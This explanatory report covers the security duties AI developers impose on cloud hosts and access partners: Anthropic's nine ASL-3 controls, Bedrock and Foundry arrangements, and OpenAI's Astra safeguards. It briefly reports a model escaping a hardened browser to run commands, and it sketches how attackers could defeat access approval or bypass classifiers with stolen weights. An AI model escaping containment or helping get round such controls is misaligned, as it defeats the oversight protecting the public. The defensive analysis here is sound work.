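# Security requirements for third-party environments that host AI models

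## What it means to run a model on another company's computers

Companies that develop large AI models seldom run them only on their own machines. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, sells them through its own service and through the commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also supplies a version for national security work on classified clouds that Amazon operates for the US government. Outside testers and contractors use the models too, often from systems that Anthropic does not administer. These clouds and outside systems are third-party environments, meaning computer systems outside the developer's control where its model runs or where people use it.

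Developers set security requirements for the organisations that host their models, partly by contract and partly through published policy. The contracts are mostly secret, so public information comes mainly from the policies, especially Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This voluntary policy on catastrophic risk dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Anthropic's published claims about its own security are self-reported, and outsiders have checked only some of them.

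### Weights and inference

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model writes useful text, and afterwards they hold most of what the developer paid for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) suggests that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Software loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, converts the request into numbers, multiplies those by the weights in a long series of steps, and produces the answer a fragment of a word at a time. The machine doing this must have the weights in its memory in usable form, so a cloud company that serves someone else's model has to hold a copy of it.

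The weights need protection from theft because many of a commercial model's safeguards are separate from the weights file. One such safeguard is a blocking classifier, a second model that reads requests and answers in real time and stops prohibited ones. The developer runs it beside the main model, but someone who stole the weights would have no reason to do so. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in how much the classifiers around them block, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises the company's second risk report. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights. But further training can probably remove them with little effort, as Anthropic concedes in a footnote to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its account of the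 AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards it switched on in May 2025.

Theft is a particular concern for Anthropic because its ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The experts it consulted thought most of the danger came from help over long periods and many exchanges, and less from single facts. A thief who runs a stolen copy on their own machines can get this extended help, and no one can monitor the use, close an account or take the copy back.

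The running model needs protection from misuse, which doesn't require stealing it. An attacker needs an account, his own or somebody else's, and perhaps a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets them past the safeguards). Anthropic counters misuse with the blocking classifiers, offline monitoring (a review of stored conversations to find misuse that the real-time checks missed) and the vetting of customers who ask for exemptions. Each of these depends on somebody being able to see the traffic, or at least run software where it passes, and on another company's platform the developer may not have that access. Misuse is easier to stop than theft because whoever notices it can close the account.

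### Hosts and access partners

A host is a partner whose machines hold the model's weights. Amazon and Google host Claude, so a break-in at either could in principle lead to theft of the weights. An access partner can use the model but does not hold its weights. Examples include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the data-labelling vendors whose contractors supply human feedback on Claude's answers. According to rud.is's summary, there are roughly 50,000 of these contractors, and only the vendors had vetted them.

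An access partner has no copy of the model's weights to steal, so the developer's concern there is who uses the model and for what. This concern is greater than with ordinary customers because access partners often work with fewer safeguards. Evaluators measuring how well a model can attack computer systems, for example, need one that will attempt the attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses two sets of outside cyber evaluations in which Claude models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards.

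### The path of a request

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock and has documented the arrangement fairly clearly. An insurance company could, for example, use Claude on Bedrock to summarise claims letters.

The insurer's program encrypts a letter for transit and sends it to Bedrock under the insurer's AWS credentials. AWS checks the credentials and passes the request, inside its own network, to what it calls a Model Deployment Account. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's user guide, each region where Bedrock operates has one such account per model developer, and Amazon's Bedrock team owns and runs them all. When a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software into these accounts. Claude runs there and summarizes the letter, and AWS sends the summary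 back to the insurer. AWS may also use automated tools to scan the exchange for abuse.

Anthropic trained the model in this example but plays no further part. AWS states that model providers cannot access the deployment accounts, and therefore cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers. AWS presents this as a protection for customers, and it does protect the insurer, because Anthropic never sees the letters. But it also means that copies of the model, Anthropic's most valuable asset, are stored across AWS regions in accounts that Anthropic's own staff cannot enter. Anthropic has to rely on AWS or an auditor to tell it what happens there.

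It is less clear whether people at AWS can read the letter. AWS tells customers in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that no human has access to inputs and outputs. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, at least in the edition for its European cloud, describes a "zero operator access" design that has exceptions for particular models. One kind of exception, described in AWS's *Data retention*, covers models whose developers require human review as a condition of offering them. AWS's own staff do this review inside AWS, without passing the content to the developer.

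Google's arrangement looks much the same from the outside. SecurityBrief reported that Google's platform handles computing capacity, scaling, load balancing and failover for Claude. Google Cloud's *Use partner models* explains that customers can keep requests in one region or use a global endpoint, where Google may serve them from any region that supports the model. Google Cloud markets Claude as inheriting "Google Cloud's full security posture". Google does not appear to have published an equivalent of AWS's statement about who can enter the accounts that hold the model. The closest statement is in Anthropic's documentation for its Cowork product, which a customer quoted on a Microsoft forum. According to that post, Sondre (2026), *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, the documentation promises that no conversation data goes to Anthropic when the model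 runs on Bedrock or on Vertex, Google's platform. The promise does not address whether Anthropic's engineers can access the copy of the model.

On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, the insurer would log in and pay through Microsoft. But Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* names Anthropic as the operator of the inference and as the data processor, the party that handles the customer's data on the customer's behalf, even where Microsoft owns the machines. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, the "zero data retention" guarantees for OpenAI's models on Azure therefore do not cover Claude, whose data handling follows Anthropic's policies. Anthropic thus operates the model in Foundry, which it cannot do in Bedrock, and the insurer has to trust Anthropic as well as Microsoft.

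### Where Claude runs

Anthropic included an inventory of its models in the February 2026 report. The first two columns below summarize that inventory, and the other two show who does what, based on the companies' own pages and the forum posts.

| Platform | Claude models there in February 2026 | Whose machines | Who operates the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, older models, some fine-tuned models | Amazon's | Amazon |
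| Google Vertex | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, older models | Google's | Google |
| Microsoft Azure | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, older models | Anthropic's at the time; since June 2026 also Microsoft's | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's own service | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, older models, some fine-tuned models | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| AWS Secret and Top Secret clouds | Claude Gov, the best version of which builds on Sonnet 4.5 | Amazon's | Unclear |

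Claude Gov is Claude with extra training for national security work, so that it refuses fewer requests of that kind. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. Anthropic said in February that it did not monitor their use of it. The two strongest commercial models of the time, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, were on every commercial platform in the table, even though both required the higher ASL-3 tier of protection.

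The Azure row has changed most since February. At that point Azure sold access to Claude but did not host it, so its place in the February inventory did not mean that Microsoft held the weights. In April, Sondre complained that Claude in Foundry still ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, unlike Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds. In June, Microsoft made a version of Claude that runs on Azure's own machines generally available (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can now choose either version, but only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available in the Azure-hosted one.

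The February inventory also left out a group of access partners, the human feedback platforms where data-labelling contractors work. Anthropic admitted in its August report that its first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The row for Anthropic's own service needs a caution because a good part of "Anthropic's infrastructure" may be rented. The security controls Anthropic lists for its weights suggest this, since they include limits on where in the cloud the weights may be stored and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. By August, rud.is reports, the company was calling this a growing problem because new computing capacity keeps coming online across several providers, whose security is not equally mature.

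### Flow-down

A developer that wants a host to guard the weights as carefully as the developer does has to write this into the contract. This practice, called flow-down, extends a security duty to any partner that handles the protected asset. Anthropic applies it to models under ASL-3, requiring partners to put in place security controls equivalent to its own.

American defence contracting has worked this way for longer. The Pentagon added clause DFARS 252.204-7012 to its procurement rules in 2013 and widened it in 2015 and 2016. A contractor that holds covered defence information (mostly technical data that is sensitive but unclassified) must protect it to a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, and report any cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours. If a subcontractor will handle the same information, the contractor must copy the clause into the subcontract, including the paragraph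 that requires the copying, so the duty applies to every subcontractor down the supply chain that handles the information. A contractor that stores the information with an outside cloud provider must also make sure the provider meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, the middle tier of the government's security baselines for cloud services.

Anthropic's requirement is similar to the Pentagon's but has weaker enforcement behind it. The government writes the Pentagon's standard, and a contractor that falsely claims to meet it risks prosecution for fraud. Anthropic wrote its own standard under a policy that it adopted voluntarily and can revise, and no outside body defines what counts as "equivalent". The companies that must meet Anthropic's standard are also some of the largest in the world, and Anthropic needs their computers.

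### Attackers and security levels

How strict such requirements should be depends on which attackers a developer hopes to stop. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to stop hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime, terrorist groups, corporate spies, state programmes that attack broadly without singling the company out, and "basic" insiders, meaning employees with no access to the systems that process weights. It excluded states that target it specifically, some ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks on flaws that nobody has yet discovered or fixed (zero-days), and "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. Anthropic's stated reason for excluding the strongest attackers has changed. In 2025 it expected its tests to confirm that the model would add little to what such attackers could already do. In February 2026 it wrote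 instead that stopping them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved, and in August, according to rud.is's summary, it added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, sets out a finer scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it would probably defeat. A developer at SL1 can stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. At SL2 it can stop a single professional with several weeks and up to $10,000, and at SL3 a cybercrime syndicate or a malicious insider, which the scale equates with about ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. SL4 covers the everyday operations of the leading state cyber agencies, with around a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million. SL5 covers the top-priority operations of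 the most capable of those agencies, with perhaps a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. ASL-3 is closest to SL3 but requires less protection against insiders. Nevo and colleagues expect a developer at SL3 to withstand them, while Anthropic excludes every insider who can get near the weights from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop.

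## The case for requiring partners to match the developer's controls

A thief who wants a model's weights can go after whichever copy is easiest to reach. If Anthropic guards its copy of Claude against criminal gangs and a cloud company guards another copy less well, the gangs will target the cloud company. Anthropic accounts for this by including attacks on cloud providers among the supply-chain attacks (break-ins through a company's suppliers) that it plans against. One answer is to let a host hold the weights only if its controls are equivalent to the developer's, and Anthropic made this part of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

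Hosting a model with a partner lets customers use it on the cloud where they already keep their data, and gives the developer the use of computers that it could not easily build itself. Anthropic says that many of its ASL-3 controls follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations, and a large cloud company has probably had most of them for years. Such a company may well also have a stronger security team than the developer. In a February post on its policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that it had put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost. This is some evidence that the standard is workable, but it comes from the developer, which did not report in the post how its partners had fared.

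### The third-party criterion

The requirement starts from a sentence that appears in both the ASL-3 standards, against misuse and against theft, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic must document "how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", including any model in a partner's environment that "may have a different set of safeguards".

The "criteria above" in the theft standard require Anthropic to do three things. It has to work out who might steal the weights and how. It has to follow recognised security practice in controlling access, vetting software and hardware, monitoring its systems and staffing its security team. It also has to plan audits, which should include attacks by independent expert testers. The sentence on third-party environments extends these criteria to copies of the model elsewhere. Strictly, though, it only obliges Anthropic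 to write an explanation, so any duty on the partner has to come from a contract.

The same sentence was already in version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024. Version 1.0, from September 2023, mentioned partners in connection with misuse of the less capable models of the time. Anthropic (2023) reported there that its distribution partners used a classifier to spot harmful prompts and answers, and it listed "partner safety evaluation" among the good practices for releasing such models.

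In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped prescribing particular technical measures for ASL-3 and instead described the results its safeguards had to achieve, according to its changelog. This approach suits a rule about third-party environments, because a developer can ask for the same result from a host with quite different machines and tools. Models in the lower ASL-2 tier, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, had a looser rule, under which Anthropic would regularly review the security of its vendors and suppliers.

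Anthropic became more specific in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. In a table matching its measures to the theft standard's criteria, it wrote that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and listed nine.

### The nine controls

Anthropic did not define the nine controls or explain what a host must do for each, so the descriptions below are based on the ordinary meaning of the terms and on what Anthropic has published about its own versions.

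Multi-factor authentication makes people prove who they are in at least two ways, usually with a password and a device they carry. It hinders an attacker who has stolen a password, often through a fake login page. The host has to require it for every account that could lead to the machines running the model, including emergency accounts that engineers seldom use. How well it works depends largely on the second proof. An attacker can talk an employee into reading out a code sent by text message. Anthropic uses physical keys that work only with particular web addresses, so a fake page at another address gets nothing from them. Anthropic's list for partners specifies "multi-factor authentication" but not which kind, so codes sent by text message would satisfy it.

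Role-based access attaches permissions to jobs, so a billing clerk's account cannot reach the model's servers. An attacker who takes over that account has to find another flaw to get there, a step known as privilege escalation. The host has to decide which few jobs need access to the model and withdraw the permission when people move to other work. Anthropic (2026) also proposed giving researchers tools that let them work without direct access to the weights, in a set of non-binding plans from October 2024 that are still on its policy page.

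Multi-party code review requires at least one other person to approve a code change before it takes effect. Without it, an engineer who cannot log in to a server may still be able to change the software that runs on it, and a few extra lines could copy the weights out of memory or switch off the logs. Review hinders both a dishonest engineer and an outsider who has taken over an honest engineer's account. The host has to review changes to the scripts that set up machines and permissions as well as to the software that runs the model, since editing either can have the same result. For its own sensitive code, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, puts named teams in charge of critical files and has engineers sign their changes cryptographically. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so a host that used an AI model in the same way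 could presumably call its review equivalent.

Integrity verification checks that the software about to run is what the reviewers approved. The system that builds a program also computes and signs a fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Before loading the program, the server recomputes the fingerprint and stops if the two differ. This hinders supply-chain attacks in which an intruder swaps a finished program or a software library for a tampered one. The host has to perform the check every time and keep the signing key away from the people who write the code. It can also check the model's weights this way, to confirm that it is loading the copy the developer delivered.

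Logical separation uses accounts, network rules and encryption keys to isolate the model's environment from the host's other systems, so the model doesn't need a separate building. Cloud companies serve many customers on shared equipment, and an intruder who gets into one part of it will try to move from there to something more valuable. The accounts that AWS keeps for each model developer are one such boundary. The host has to keep testing a boundary after setting it up, because a single mistaken network rule can open it. Anthropic runs automatic tests of this kind on its own infrastructure code. One of them checks that traffic can't pass between two machines that should be isolated from each other.

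Insider threat protections concern the host's own staff, and the term is the vaguest of the nine. In 2024, Anthropic planned to teach employees about the risk, encourage them to report it and divide access so that no one person had too much. A host would normally also run background checks and watch for odd behaviour, such as an employee downloading far more than the job requires. These measures hinder someone who has taken a bribe or holds a grudge, although ASL-3 itself does not aim to stop insiders who can get near the weights.

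Audit logging records who did what and when. It lets defenders notice an attack in progress or reconstruct it afterwards, though it does not stop one. It is most useful against slow thefts, and copying several terabytes of weights can take a while. The host has to store the logs where the engineers they track cannot alter them, and someone has to read them or set up software that does. Anthropic gathers its own security logs in one place and has automatic alerts for suspicious activity.

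Penetration testing means hiring people to attack a system and report how they got in. They typically find problems such as badly configured cloud storage or forgotten accounts, which the host then has to fix. The scope of the test matters because a cloud company can test its general platform every year without ever letting the testers attack the accounts that hold the model. Anthropic planned to test its own systems with simulated attacks by insiders and through software suppliers, and a host would need similar tests to match those controls.

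The last control, access approval, requires a second person to agree before an employee can access a machine that serves the model. Anthropic calls its version two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights identifies himself with a physical key and gives a reason, and a second person must authorise the request when he makes it. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic intends this to make an attacker who takes over a single account less likely to reach the weights.

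### An engineer asks for access

Suppose a server running Claude at a cloud company starts returning errors, and the engineer on call wants to log in to find out why. No one at the company, including her, has standing permission to log in.

An engineer investigating a server fault signs in with her physical key, and the system confirms that her role allows her to request access to that group of servers. She files a request that names the server, cites the fault report and asks for one hour. A second engineer checks that the fault exists and asks whether the error logs, which contain no weights, would be enough. She has already checked them and they don't explain the problem, so he approves the request. The system records the commands she types and issues a temporary credential that works only for that server and expires at the end of the hour, even if she forgets to log out. She finds a faulty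 chip, takes the server out of service and logs out.

An attacker who had only the engineer's password could not get in, because he would also need her key. If he had put malicious software on her laptop, he could wait until she used the key and then act in her name, but he would still have to invent a fault and convince the second engineer. He might instead try to change the server's software so that it sends the weights out, but another engineer would have to approve the code. If he substituted a tampered program after the review, the integrity check should reject it. The nine controls work together, so a host that left out code review would make access approval much less useful.

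The second engineer is a weak point because he sees many requests and almost all of them are honest. Anthropic has described a similar problem among its own staff, who approve commands that Claude proposes in a programming tool called Claude Code. Anthropic reported that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, and thought the likely reason was that reviewers rarely see anything malicious and so become less careful. Approving a colleague's login differs from approving an AI system's command, but the same habit could easily form.

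Even a legitimate access request carries some risk, because an engineer with full control of the server may be able to read the weights in its memory. Approval limits who gets this access and for how long. A careful host could give the engineer diagnostic tools that cannot read the model's memory, but none of the nine controls expressly requires that.

### What "equivalent" leaves open

Anthropic's public documents are unclear about how closely a host's controls must resemble Anthropic's own. On a literal reading of the May 2025 table, a host complies if it has all nine named controls. On a looser reading, it can use quite different measures as long as they stop the same attackers. The sentence in the policy supports the looser reading, since it allows for partners having other safeguards.

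The two readings can give opposite answers. A host might build its servers so that no employee can ever log in, and have its engineers replace faulty machines without opening them. It would fail the literal test because it has no procedure for approving access, even though there is no access to approve and its design is safer than the one in the example above. A host that protects its accounts with text-message codes would pass the account-protection part of the test, even though it is easier to break into. The looser reading handles both cases better, but it requires a judge who can tell whether unfamiliar measures would stop the same attackers, which is much harder than checking for nine items.

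Parts of Anthropic's standard do not transfer to a host. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security work, and had 5.2% in May 2025, but it would make little sense to demand that share from Amazon, many of whose employees work in warehouses. Anthropic also says it introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3, but its list for partners names only nine. The word "including" before the list leaves room for more, so an outsider cannot tell whether a host must also match other controls, such as the limits on data leaving secure networks or the decoys Anthropic sets up to catch intruders.

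The developer's controls also change over time. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next tasks, so a host that matched those controls exactly at that time would have had gaps too. A contract would have to state whether the host must keep up as Anthropic closes those gaps. The standard could also fall, because Anthropic reserved the right in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable protection.

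Requiring a host to match the developer's controls also can't make the host more secure than the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons. SL4 is one level above the RAND level closest to ASL-3. For the same models, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. A host could therefore match Anthropic's plan in full and still fall short of the security Anthropic recommends for the industry.

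Under version 2.2, Anthropic judged whether its own safeguards, including those at its partners, were good enough. Its staff wrote a report arguing that the company met the standard, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the decision. They shared it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, and had to renew their approval at least once a year. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviewed major contracts with deployment partners and interpreted the policy. In practice, the person best placed to decide what counted as equivalent worked for the company that wanted the partnership.

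Anthropic has a strong reason to judge a host's controls honestly, because it would suffer from a theft, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because it needs the host's computers and customers. Version 2.2 of its policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had documented Amazon's controls without having to consider whether those controls would keep out a thief.

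Version 2.2 explains what Anthropic would do if it could not meet ASL-3 straight away, but it contains no separate procedure for a partner that falls short. Anthropic would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If none was adequate, it would withdraw the model if protection against misuse was weak, or delete the weights if protection against theft was weak. It would also stop training models of similar or greater capability until it met the theft standard. Anthropic expected to need the stronger steps only rarely.

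The obvious way to apply this to a weak host would be to have it isolate the model or, failing that, delete its copy, while other platforms carried on as before. But the policy could also be read more strictly, so that one weak host would put the model out of compliance everywhere, because the sentence on third-party environments is one of the criteria Anthropic has to meet for the standard as a whole. The policy also sets no deadline for partners to fix problems or report a break-in, whereas the Pentagon's clause requires a report within 72 hours. Anthropic's contracts may contain such terms. On a platform like Bedrock, Anthropic would have to ask AWS to delete the copy and could not check for itself that it was gone.

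### What became of the requirement

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Previous versions had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 partly through general goals and partly through lists of required controls, and Anthropic now called the lists "overly rigid". It kept the two tiers as descriptions, with much the same goals and the same excluded attackers. The new policy applies to all models that Anthropic's first risk report covers, including those released under earlier versions. In version 2.2, the third-party criterion was in a chapter on assessing safeguards. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such chapter, and its main headings are industry recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance.

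Anthropic said it made the rewrite because it had struggled to tell whether a model had passed a capability threshold, governments had moved slowly, and the safeguards it expected more powerful models to need looked impossible for one company to achieve. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. None of the reasons it gave concerned partners, so the change to the partner requirement looks like a side effect of that separation.

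There is a reasonable case for dropping the lists, because a fixed list can penalise a better design, as the host with no logins shows, and attackers can change their methods before a company revises its policy. But a list is easy to copy into a contract, and it gives outsiders specific questions to ask a cloud company. Anthropic concedes a related drawback in version 3.4, where its recommendations to the industry now call for strong arguments that a model is safe. It accepts that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

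Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The passage lists classifiers, access controls for trusted users, ways of looking for jailbreaks and "a number of noteworthy security controls". The specifics may change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. The passage does not mention partners. The closest it comes is a recommendation that the industry centrally control third-party applications and software updates, but this concerns outside software on the developer's machines and has little to do with running the developer's model on someone else's machines.

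That promise may still cover the nine controls, because the words "ASL-3 protections" link to Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, and the duty on partners was part of what Anthropic activated then. If it does, Anthropic can still replace any of the nine with something it considers at least as robust. A footnote weakens the promise a little further, since Anthropic describes its column of company plans there as an overview of commitments made elsewhere. Existing contracts are probably firmer. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, a host that promised nine controls in 2025 must still provide them even if the policy changes.

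Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, lists ten notable security controls but does not present any of them as a requirement for partners. Some clearly describe Anthropic's own premises. One, for example, allows only approved devices managed by Anthropic to log in to systems containing model weights. Engineers at Amazon and Google presumably do not use such devices, so this control can do little to protect the copies of Claude there. The list also omits several of the nine controls from 2025, including code review and penetration testing, and Anthropic did not state whether hosts still had to have them.

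Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals that the company promises to grade itself on in public but does not treat as hard commitments. None of the examples Anthropic gave when it introduced the roadmap dealt with partners' controls. They included central records of its own AI development and research into much stronger security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

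Anthropic's concern in the August 2026 risk report about the uneven security of its computing suppliers, noted by rud.is, bears more directly on hosts. It suggests that some suppliers are less secure than Anthropic, which would have had little reason to worry about the differences if all of them matched or exceeded its own security.

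## What other developers and the law require of hosts

OpenAI also sells its models through other companies' clouds. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its strongest released model, named Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock among the places where customers would be able to use the model. OpenAI has as much reason as Anthropic to care how hosts guard its weights, but neither its main account of Astra's safeguards nor the framework it wrote for regulators contains anything like Anthropic's requirement of equivalent controls.

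### OpenAI's requirements for Astra

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. Anyone who stole the weights would gain much of this ability.

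OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for a model at this level, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Many of the requirements for Astra therefore concern OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, set out the first of these requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

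Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model. It designed its network controls so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet or its other internal networks. Automated monitors check what Astra does whenever it uses tools. If they raise a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, so matching it would be expensive for a cloud company. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back until the new requirements were in place.

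These requirements are strict but mainly meant to stop the model from attacking something or escaping its test environment. *Path to Astra* does not discuss theft of the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, covers it briefly. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), restricts access to them, limits outgoing network traffic and watches for attempts to copy weights out. The passages on these measures do not mention partner hosts.

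In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to give outside testers "recommended security controls" for high-risk evaluations. A recommendation is weaker than Anthropic's "must", and testers are usually access partners rather than hosts. The security requirements in *Path to Astra* do not expressly cover OpenAI's cloud partners.

Those partners probably hold the weights. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) says the "Amazon Bedrock inference engine" provides the security customers need, which suggests that Amazon runs Astra on its own machines, as it does Claude. OpenAI very likely required security terms in the contract before handing over such a model. But outsiders can't tell whether Amazon has to isolate and encrypt Astra as OpenAI does, or whether OpenAI accepted Bedrock's usual arrangements. OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations,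 but this restricted who could use the model and did little to limit who stored it.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It lists protections for "unreleased model weights" that overlap a good deal with Anthropic's nine controls. These protections include multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, screening of staff and contractors, and penetration tests. OpenAI also has outside auditors examine its security programme against general industry standards such as ISO 27001.

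OpenAI's framework comes close to the subject of hosts in one line, which states that access controls and inspections protect the "physical security of hosting infrastructure". This may include Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres, but the framework does not identify who inspects them or describe what happens if one fails an inspection. It also does not list any duties that OpenAI passes on to cloud companies. The screening of "employees and contractors" would not normally cover Amazon's engineers, since they are not employees or contractors of OpenAI.

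### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Most large developers have now published a safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve, including those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Amazon and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. Several of the twelve companies also host models, but a policy of this kind usually covers the models a company develops itself. Amazon wrote its policy for its own models, so a customer can't infer from it how Amazon must treat Astra or Claude.

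Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, bases its policy on capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The latest version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April, added a stricter security standard called Security Level 2+, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary. The commentary also criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgement with little external accountability. Google has less need than Anthropic for a rule about hosts because it runs Gemini, its main family of models, largely in its own data centres. It still has some need for one because it also sells a version of Gemini that runs on machines in a customer's building.

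Microsoft is mostly a host itself, for OpenAI and, since June, for Claude. The requirements OpenAI and Anthropic place on it therefore matter more here than those it places on other hosts, but those contracts are not public. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, that could threaten national security or public safety.

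Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so a host can hardly be required to keep them secret. For more dangerous models, Meta's policy, first issued in February 2025, called for restricting access to a small group inside the company and protecting the weights against hacking. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it aimed for security good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information, which is close to Anthropic's target under ASL-3. Microsoft began hosting xAI's Grok models on Azure in May 2025, so an attacker could steal that information from a data center that xAI does not run.

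Although there are few rules for hosts, the developers broadly agree that weights need protection and that more capable models need more of it. Anthropic has publicly gone further by applying the same standard to copies of its weights held elsewhere. The other developers may well do this in their contracts, and a host with a good security team would probably expect it.

### The European Code of Practice

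The European Union's AI Act makes the developer responsible for security. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (roughly, one capable enough to cause large-scale harm) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't limit this to buildings that the provider owns. On a natural reading, it also covers a data centre in which Amazon runs OpenAI's Astra, so OpenAI would be responsible for cybersecurity there.

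The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the duty. A developer that signs it first names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include outsiders not working for a state and also insiders, whom ASL-3 covers only in part. The developer then puts in place a set of measures for "unreleased" weights:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
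- encryption while the weights are stored or in transit, and, where appropriate, hardware that protects them in use;
- restricted physical access to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices;
- background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights;
- outside security reviews and simulated attacks.

Several of these make little sense if they apply only to the developer's own sites. A register of every location is incomplete without Amazon's cloud regions, and the inspections would miss most of the buildings where the model runs for customers. The Code counts a model as "unreleased" if the public cannot download its weights, even if it is sold through a cloud. The Code therefore extends to third parties through the developer, which has to obtain the necessary promises from its host. Unlike the Pentagon's rules, it contains no general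 clause that the host must copy into its own contracts.

A developer can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. This resembles the looser reading of Anthropic's "equivalent", and it likewise requires an expert to judge whether the alternative qualifies. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office ultimately makes that judgment. The Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

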